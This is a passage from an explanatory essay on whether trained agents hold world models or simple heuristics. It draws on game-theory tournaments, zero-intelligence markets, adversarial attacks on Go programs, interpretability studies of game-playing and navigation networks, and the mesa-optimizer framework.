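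Chang and colleagues traced the harm to overestimated values. A search selects the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to select actions whose values the agent has overestimated, especially those the agent has rarely tried. They trained several value estimators and used the lowest estimate. With this change, searching helped, and their method beat leading model-free and model-based rivals across more than 50 tasks. Planning therefore still improves the best agents on these benchmarks, but methods of this kind often look only about three steps ahead and use an estimate learned from experience for everything after that.

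## Simple strategies against other agents

In several well-studied games and markets, agents with no model of other minds have done well, because of who their opponents were or how the rules worked. People often think social life requires such models because another agent, unlike a falling Tetris piece, may watch the player and respond.

### Tit-for-tat and its opponents

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Over many rounds, each can respond to what the other did earlier.

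Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated game. Every program played every other, and the one with the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's entry, *tit-for-tat*, won the first tournament against 13 others and the second against 62. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it stores only one move and makes no predictions.

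Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It never finishes more than five points behind, since an opponent that has exploited it once must give the five points back before doing so again. It wins tournaments by getting other players to cooperate, so its success depends on which players it meets. Suppose six programs play matches of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament, and each program either plays tit-for-tat or always defects.

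| Field | Total for each tit-for-tat player | Total for each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tit-for-tat, 3 defectors | 1,356 | 767 |
| 2 tit-for-tat, 4 defectors | 1,053 | 763 |
| 1 tit-for-tat, 5 defectors | 750 | 759 |

One partner is enough to put tit-for-tat far ahead, but without any it comes last.

Tit-for-tat had many programs to cooperate with in Axelrod's second tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and reran the tournament 25,000 times. The programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, partly because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before and designed their programs to cooperate with it. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit-for-tat but checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent seems random or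 hostile, won 31 per cent.

Knight and colleagues then added 209 other strategies. Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place, so tit-for-tat finished lower. Errors also reduce tit-for-tat's score. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another error breaks the pattern. When one move in a hundred went wrong in the original field, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

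In the largest study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran about 45,600 tournaments, with fields drawn at random from 195 strategies. Some tournaments included errors, and some had matches that could end at any time. Tit-for-tat was not among the 15 best strategies in any kind of tournament. In the standard kind, its median finish was about a third of the way down the field, according to an earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020). No strategy did well in every kind. Winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. Tit-for-tat comes close to this by copying its opponents, which Glynatsi and colleagues suggest may explain its early success.

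In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents. These strategies took ten of the top 15 places in standard tournaments, which isn't surprising because many of the training opponents also played in those later tournaments. Some of the trained strategies are small neural networks, but the one that won the enlarged version of Axelrod's tournament is a lookup table. Training filled the table with moves that work well against the tournament's players, so the program benefits from knowledge of its opponents without predicting what any of them will do.

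A model of the opponent did help when players made mistakes. With error rates of up to 10 per cent, the best strategy was DBS, which won at least half the tournaments it entered. DBS, designed by Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau, learns a model of its opponent, uses it to judge whether an unexpected defection was accidental or intentional, and searches ahead for its own best move.

### When a longer memory gains nothing

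When two players repeat the same game indefinitely, one who remembers a thousand rounds has no advantage over one who remembers only the last. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Whatever the player with the longer memory does, some strategy that uses no more memory than the opponent has would leave both players' average scores unchanged.

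Suppose Ann copies Bob's last move, except that after he defects she cooperates half the time. Bob counts rounds, cooperating twice and then defecting once, over and over. He averages 3.17 points a round and Ann averages 2.33. Now suppose Bob stops counting and looks only at the last round. If both players cooperated, he defects with probability two-thirds, and otherwise he cooperates. Both averages stay the same.

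The two-thirds comes from Bob's original cycle, in which he defected after two-thirds of the rounds where both had cooperated. In general, let *H* be the recent history that both players remember and *L* the older history that only Bob remembers. His equivalent short-memory strategy chooses each move *b* with probability

$$P(b \mid H) = \sum_L P(b \mid H, L)\,P(L \mid H).$$

Ann's move depends only on *H*, so once we know *H*, the older history doesn't help predict what she will do. Bob therefore can't use it to match his moves to hers any better. Each pair of moves comes up as often as before, and since the scores depend only on those frequencies, they stay the same.

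Despite the lemma, Bob may still need a long memory to find the short strategy. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that he doesn't know in advance which histories to average over. The equivalent strategy also differs between opponents, so in a tournament a long memory can help a player work out which opponent it is facing. Glynatsi and colleagues stress that the result holds strictly only for pairs. In the evolving populations simulated in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018), players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well against a single opponent.

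Once Bob knows how Ann plays, he needs very little of that knowledge to play well. His best reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which earns 3.25 points a round. Against any fixed opponent who remembers only the previous round, Bob has a best reply that assigns one move to each of that round's four possible outcomes. There are 16 such rules, so the reply contains at most four bits of information about the opponent.

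A theory of mind matters more if the opponent might change strategy. Press and Dyson used their lemma to find strategies that extort an unfair share. In one, Ann remembers only the last round, but her moves ensure that she averages three times as many points above the mutual-defection score of 1 as Bob does. If Bob just adjusts his play to raise his own score, he ends up always cooperating and earns 1.91 points a round while Ann earns 3.73. If he realises that Ann may be watching for his response, he can refuse to cooperate and hold out for a fairer split. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", refusing only lowers his score.

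### Markets of random traders

In a *double auction*, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Experiments had shown that people in such auctions quickly approach the price at which supply equals demand, although none of them knows that price. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls how he and Dan Gode found that much simpler traders also approach it. Their students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one by their teachers, so the two wrote theirs in a single line of code. Each seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the item is worth to it.

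A market of six of these *zero-intelligence* buyers and six such sellers achieved about 99 per cent of the greatest possible gains from trade, almost the same as a market of people. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and published the result in 1993 as *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*.

A small market shows how the no-loss limits on bids and asks help. Suppose three buyers value an item at $100, $60 and $10, and three sellers have costs of $20, $80 and $90. The best outcome is a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $20 seller, which gains $80. If the $100 buyer buys from the $90 seller and the $60 buyer from the $20 seller, the total gain is $10 + $40 = $50, or 63 per cent of the maximum. This is the worst possible result if trading continues until no pair can trade without a loss. Without the limits, all three pairs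 would eventually trade, and the market would lose $20 overall. Random bidding also makes the best trade more likely, because the $100 buyer tends to bid the most and the $20 seller tends to ask the least.

The result depends on the shape of supply and demand. In a simple model with one ideal pair of traders and an unlimited number of less suitable ones, Sunder reports that expected efficiency can fall to about 80 per cent. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) disputes a related claim, that prices in these markets approach the equilibrium, and shows that average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. For example, if ten sellers each have a cost of $50 and five buyers each value the item at $100, competition between the sellers should bring the price down to $50, but random traders will settle on prices anywhere from $50 to $100. The market still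 becomes fully efficient once all five buyers have bought, because every sale gains $50 whatever the price. Cliff and Bruten found that traders with simple learning traded at prices much closer to those of human traders.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the market's rules. Gode and Sunder described the limits on bids as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that no market organiser knows what an item is worth to each buyer, so refusing to trade at a loss is part of the traders' own rationality. This seems right, so the traders have slightly more than zero intelligence.

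But the auction's rules also matter. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so the remaining traders drew new prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders with and without this rule. When each trader had only one chance to name a price, average efficiency was 91 per cent with the rule and 50 per cent without it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that learning by the traders greatly improved efficiency without the rule but slightly reduced it with the rule.

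Most of the efficiency of such a market comes from the auction, which gives traders who merely avoid losses many chances to find a suitable partner. The efficiency alone is therefore not evidence that the traders understand supply and demand. Like the blind term in Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, the auction accounts for order that the agents' own information did not produce.

A market can be efficient even if it contains traders who trade poorly. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder noted that profits were distributed less well among their random traders than among people. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find strategies that earned more in markets of zero-intelligence traders.

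### An opponent who searches for weaknesses

A simple rule can be harder to exploit than a far more sophisticated agent. In a long match without errors, no opponent can average more than 3 points a round against tit-for-tat, and the way to get 3 is to cooperate.

Computer programs have beaten the best human Go players since 2016. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring.

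The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after further training, the attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024, but another retrained attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching about 65,000 visits per move. The extra training helped, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program, but KataGo still misplayed positions that people find easy to play correctly.

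KataGo has a world model despite these defeats. It plans with the exact rules of Go, so it can predict perfectly how any sequence of moves will change the board. It loses because it misevaluates some positions, and its search uses those evaluations to decide which moves to examine. MuZero had a similar problem in unfamiliar mazes, where even a perfect simulator did not make up for poor estimates.

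The defeats also don't show that KataGo chooses its moves by a crude rule. Its network may fail to represent the ring as a single connected group, or it may represent the group correctly but misjudge whether it is safe. Either fault could lead to the same blunder, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internal activity. The attack on the May 2024 version used a larger, oblong ring. This is consistent with KataGo having learned to handle particular shapes rather than rings in general, but the games alone can't confirm it.

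KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was evidence only of how well it handles the kinds of position that ordinary play produces. An attacker deliberately creates a distribution shift by steering the game towards the positions the program handles worst. The theorem about many goals assumes near-best performance on every goal up to a given depth, and even a program that beats every professional may not meet that assumption.

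## What trained networks turn out to contain

Explaining why KataGo misplays rings of stones would require examining its network's *activations*, the numbers the network calculates between input and output. Researchers have examined the activations of networks that play games, solve puzzles, give directions and do arithmetic. Some of these networks track a world that nobody described to them, and a few look ahead before they act, while others do well at their task with much simpler methods.

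### Probes, interventions and consistency tests

A *probe* is a small program trained to predict some feature of the world from a network's activations. For the robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, we could drive it round its building, record its activations and which room it is in, train a probe on part of the record and test it on the rest. A flexible probe might learn to recognise the room by itself, so researchers also run the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input. If the probe is simple and is accurate only on the trained network, the network has a state representation as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, though the network might never use it.

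An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the variable that a probe reads. We alter the activations so that the probe reads room C while the robot is in room A. If the robot then raises its suction, as it does on C's carpet, the variable controls the suction. Showing that a network uses a model to plan takes more evidence. The altered variable must describe what would happen after a possible action, and altering it must change which action the network chooses.

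A *consistency test* uses only a robot's behaviour. If two routes lead to the same room, the same moves are possible from there whichever route the robot took. If the robot's choices imply otherwise, they don't fit any single floor plan. Passing such tests is evidence that a model can be recovered from the robot's behaviour, like the transition probabilities that Richens and colleagues extracted from agents' choices, but neither passing nor failing shows what is inside the robot.

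### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier ones. It received only the names of squares, without the board or the rules.

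After a network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because another version never saw a game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to read the colour of every square. A flexible probe got 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when used on an untrained network. A linear probe, the simplest kind, got more than 20 per cent wrong, so the trained network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way.

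The earlier linear probes had used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for black can't follow the switch. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

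Interventions showed that the network uses this board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one disc's colour in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Against those moves, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce and that therefore could not have appeared in training.

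The result has held up in larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found the board layout in all of them.

Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each move to update the board move by move, as a person would. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. Researchers who traced its individual neurons in 2024 found that it works out the board with many local rules instead. Under one rule, if a disc has just been placed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The rule applies only to those squares, so the same pattern one row lower needs its own rule.

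Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and single neurons in three of the layers reliably detected about three-quarters of them. The researchers' best guess was that the network contains only a large collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out a more general procedure alongside them.

Some of the rules seem to bypass the board. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the completed board. They suggest that the network may find these moves by a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. Editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

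### Look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT tracks the current board but isn't trained to win. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search switched off. The network processes a position in a single pass and assigns a probability to every legal move.

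They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should store important information for h4 before the knight moves.

The network keeps separate activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, for example with a piece missing, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the real run. Patching the third move's landing square had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an average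 effect equivalent to cutting it from 50 to 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing it had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. This was much larger than the effect of removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network together. A probe of the trained network identified the third move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of an untrained network.

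This is strong evidence because the three methods could have disagreed. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly between positions.

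The network may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Patching and probing gave similar results in these puzzles and in the solved ones, so the look-ahead was working. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

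Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. Its training did not directly cause the errors, since the search that produces Leela's training targets put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct moves. A preference for safety presumably works well in ordinary games. An inspector who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong moves.

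### Plans in a Sokoban player

Leela's network learned to imitate the results of a search, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it learned to look ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, with no search results to imitate. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can't pull a box back, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

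The agent's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers in each layer for every square, and the network updates it three times before each move. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes using the memory did far better than probes using the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes ran into an obstacle at first and then changed. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

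They then built 200 levels with a short route and a long one for the agent to walk, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. In the agent's memory, they marked the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the first step of the long route with the correct direction. They left the rest of the long route for the agent to work out.

| Goal of the edit | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
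|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for edits to the last layer. Edits to the first layer were less effective, especially for boxes, where they succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. Particular numbers in the network's memory stand for "a box will leave this square to the right", with others for the other directions. The network fills in routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it, leaving room for another. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

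The network's weights encode the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, which the network needs to extend a route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a transition model. The weights, together with the edits that changed the agent's plans, are the best evidence so far that model-free training can produce a model used for planning. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

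The planner also contains a heuristic. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so shorter routes are better, but the network doesn't appear to compare lengths. Like Simon's chess player, it looks ahead and tends to settle for the first route it finds that connects a box to a target, which is usually a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

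A probe that predicts well can still be a poor guide to what the network uses. Some of the numbers that the earlier probes picked up merely accompanied the plan. When the researchers tried to redirect the agent's own movements, edits based on a probe succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for edits to the numbers they had identified.

This kind of network suits Sokoban because its memory has a place for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

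### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can give nearly perfect answers while containing little information about its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The program has no information about the board, but we could discover this from its moves only after a column filled up.

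In the main experiment, transformers learned to predict the next turn in directions for taxi rides on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each set of directions began with a start and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and one from random walks.

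All three networks did very well on the usual tests. The first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. They then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

| Trained on | Next turn legal | Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Trips completed with 10% random detours |
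|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Varied shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 100% |

The first network's success rate fell from 99 to 69 per cent when one turn in a hundred had a random detour. The third network withstood detours at half of all turns, and it still completed 74 per cent of its trips with detours at three-quarters of turns.

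Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. The drawing had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When they added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network had no coherent map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas showed in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) that this conclusion was wrong for that network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also ran 200 tests in which they let the taxi reach one neighbour of its destination, then edited its position in the activations to another neighbour that called for a different turn. The network made the new turn in 93 per cent of these tests, compared with 8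 per cent when the edits used random intersections.

The network also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then a legal turn, the activity for the correct next intersection usually rose the most.

The mistakes came from the way the network stores its map. It has fewer dimensions than there are intersections, so the activity patterns for different intersections overlap. If the pattern for the taxi's true position is weak, another intersection's pattern can become the strongest, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. This happened mostly when the taxi was on a long trip and still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the pattern for the correct position raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the consistency score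 from 0.52 to 0.69. Random mistakes were a poor comparison because the network's mistakes cluster in particular situations.

The network can have a good map without using it to plan. Beckmann and colleagues found that it has a variable, which they call a compass, for the direction of the destination. The network favours turns that are legal at its present intersection and lead roughly toward the destination. Without the compass, it still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. As far as these mechanisms show, the network navigates by applying a simple rule to an accurate state representation, without comparing routes.

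The older verdict does hold for the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route. The same probes reached 90 per cent accuracy for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, and recovered few of the streets. These networks also had a working compass, which was enough for ordinary trips. Their failure on detours is consistent with having a compass but little of the map.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better on this task, while wider ones did hardly any better. The paper also changed the test trips so that they required planning no further ahead than the training trips had, because otherwise a failure of planning can look like a faulty map.

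### Orbits, sums and seating plans

A more demanding test is whether a network can use what it has learned for something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets circling their suns until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

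$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit them, they got nonsensical laws, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

This is good evidence that the network had no general notion of force ready to use. It may still have learned something systematic about orbits. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses decades before Newton, so the original task could be done without forces. Further training on a small sample may also fail to use information the network has.

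The researchers ran a similar test on Othello networks. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained each network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. The networks did so only weakly, and they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

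Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping inside the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns of activity. The network also contains an accurate map. The grouping limits the damage when the network confuses two such intersections, because its next turn will still be legal and it often recovers its position afterwards. Grouping by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a map.

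The heuristics are easier to see in arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do sums with many narrow rules, not the column-by-column method taught in schools. It classified individual neurons by the rule each one follows. One neuron, for example, favours the answer 5 and responds to results between 4 and 6. Such rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 47 + 36, a rule that favours answers in the eighties and another that favours answers ending in 3 would together pick out 83.

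Language models have also failed consistency tests on logic puzzles. Vafa and colleagues gave them clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 answered every question correctly when the clues determined everyone's seat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its consistency score was 0.21.

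Newer models have long since overtaken the one that got that score, so it doesn't indicate how today's leading models would do. The lesson that correct answers don't guarantee consistency still applies. The networks that researchers have traced most fully are small and specialized. Leela's has 109 million parameters, and the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion. They prove that ordinary training can produce maps and planners, but they don't show how common either is in frontier models.

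### When a collection of heuristics becomes a model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues treat heuristics and world models as alternatives, and describe their orbit network as having piecemeal heuristics in place of a compact world model. Beckmann and colleagues would ask which parts of the environment a network represents, how it finds its place among them, and when it uses them reliably. They think whether it has a world model is the wrong question.

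Othello-GPT shows why contrasting heuristics with state representations can mislead. Each of its rules is a heuristic because it uses only a few squares. Together the rules cover the whole board and produce an accurate representation of it, which the network uses to predict moves. A network can therefore have both, because heuristics can be its method of calculating the state representation.

Knowledge that many decisions share still differs from knowledge stored separately for each one, and interventions can measure the difference. Suppose a fault stops our robot from moving directly from room D to room C. In its table of sixteen moves, three entries should change to clockwise: those for going from D to C, from D to B and from A to C. If the robot calculates its moves from one stored estimate for each door, changing one estimate will correct all three. If it only has the table, we must correct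 each entry separately. In a robot with some shared estimates and some separate entries, changing one estimate might correct two of the three.

We can edit one fact in a network and count how many of the decisions that depend on it change correctly. The result is a matter of degree, which supports the view that there is no sharp line between heuristics and a model. Othello-GPT scores very well on its own task, where editing one square removed about 96 per cent of the errors in its list of legal moves. The labelling test suggests that Othello networks use much less of this knowledge on new tasks. A complete measurement would include both tests and report which tasks they covered.

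Another useful measurement is how much machinery a network needs as its environment grows. Othello-GPT would need more local rules on a larger board. The Sokoban network learned on grids ten squares wide, and it uses the same rule to extend a route anywhere on the grid. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights for that rule by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level forty squares wide. This worked partly because engineers had designed the network to apply the same weights to every square. Othello-GPT had no such help and had to learn from the games even that C4 is next to B4.

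## Predicting an AI agent's internals from its training environment

If nobody has traced a large agent's mechanisms, we may have to predict its internals from the environment it learned in. The table lists properties that affect whether a simple rule can succeed.

| Property | Premise it satisfies or defeats | Internals it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Number and novelty of goals | Many goals satisfy the main premise of the theorems about regulators and general agents. A single familiar goal defeats it. | Few: stored responses. Many and new: knowledge of the dynamics that many decisions share |
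| Data per situation | Scarce data can defeat the premise of near-best performance. | Scarce: simple rules or strong priors. Plentiful: finely tuned responses |
| Feedback and delay | Prompt feedback defeats the premise that the agent must act on stored information. | Prompt: error-correcting rules. Late: prediction |
| Hidden state | It satisfies the premise that the agent must remember what it can no longer see. | Memory and a state representation |
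| Reversibility | Irreversible steps defeat the premise that the agent can recover from any mistake. | Reversible: trial and error. Irreversible: look-ahead, or a rule that avoids the step |
| Determinism | A fixed start without chance events defeats the premise that success requires observation. | Deterministic: memorised sequences. Random: responses to the present state |
| Opponents | An opponent who seeks out weaknesses can defeat the premise of near-best performance. | Fixed: a short reply. Adaptive: a model of the opponent, or a cautious rule that is hard to exploit |
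| Distribution shift | A large variety of shifts satisfies the premise of the theorem about causal models. | None: any correlation that held in training. Many: causal knowledge |

A property of an environment can violate a theorem's premise and still favour a world model. For example, a building with a one-way staircase falls outside the theorem about many goals, yet the robot gains most from predicting its next step at those stairs.

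There is some direct evidence that training fits an agent's rules to its environment. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) trained small networks that could copy other agents or try something themselves. Networks trained in different environments learned similar copying strategies, but the details differed to suit each environment.

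### Equal scores, different internals

The table concerns what an environment rewards. Several solutions may earn the same reward, and then something else determines which one training finds.

*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) trained the same kind of small network on a decision task either by rewarding it or by showing it the correct answers. Both methods produced accurate networks, but the rewarded ones relied much more on activity that kept cycling without exactly repeating, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. Starting from a wider spread of random weights greatly increased this cycling in the rewarded networks and made almost no difference in the others. The task was the same, so the learning method and the starting weights must have shaped the internals.

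An equation from evolutionary biology, the *Price equation*, helps explain how rewards and starting points interact. In its simplest form, if *z* is a trait and *w* is success, the average level of the trait changes in each round of selection by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose our robot plans in 20 of every 100 attempts. Planned attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time and the rest succeed 60 per cent of the time. If training makes each kind's share of future attempts equal to its share of the successes, the planned share rises to 18/(18 + 48), or about 27 per cent. If the robot had planned in only one attempt in 100, the planned share would have risen by about half a percentage point. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, reward would not change the share.

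*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this equation to track traits that never appeared in the reward. Traits that tended to accompany good actions spread, and those that tended to accompany bad ones declined. An agent can therefore acquire a habit that contributed nothing to its success. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for language models trained on problems with checkable answers, and shows that a correct but less general strategy can also lose ground to others.

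### When learned search beats stored heuristics

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to predict when training will produce a planner. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Likewise, a trained network may contain only the results of the training process's search. A trained network that does its own searching is called a *mesa-optimizer*.

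They expected no search in a network that plays tic-tac-toe, since a few simple rules give perfect play. For more varied environments they offered a small model, which measures selection in bits. Each bit halves the number of policies still in contention. Training supplies *P* bits, and the environment contains *N* situations that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of the training. The rest goes into stored responses, and the *N* situations have to share it. The network's own search applies in full to whatever situation it is in, so each situation gets

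$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. The model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest. Hubinger and colleagues give no figures, but we can try *P* = 100 and *f*(*x*) = *x*².

| Situations | Search | Stored tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

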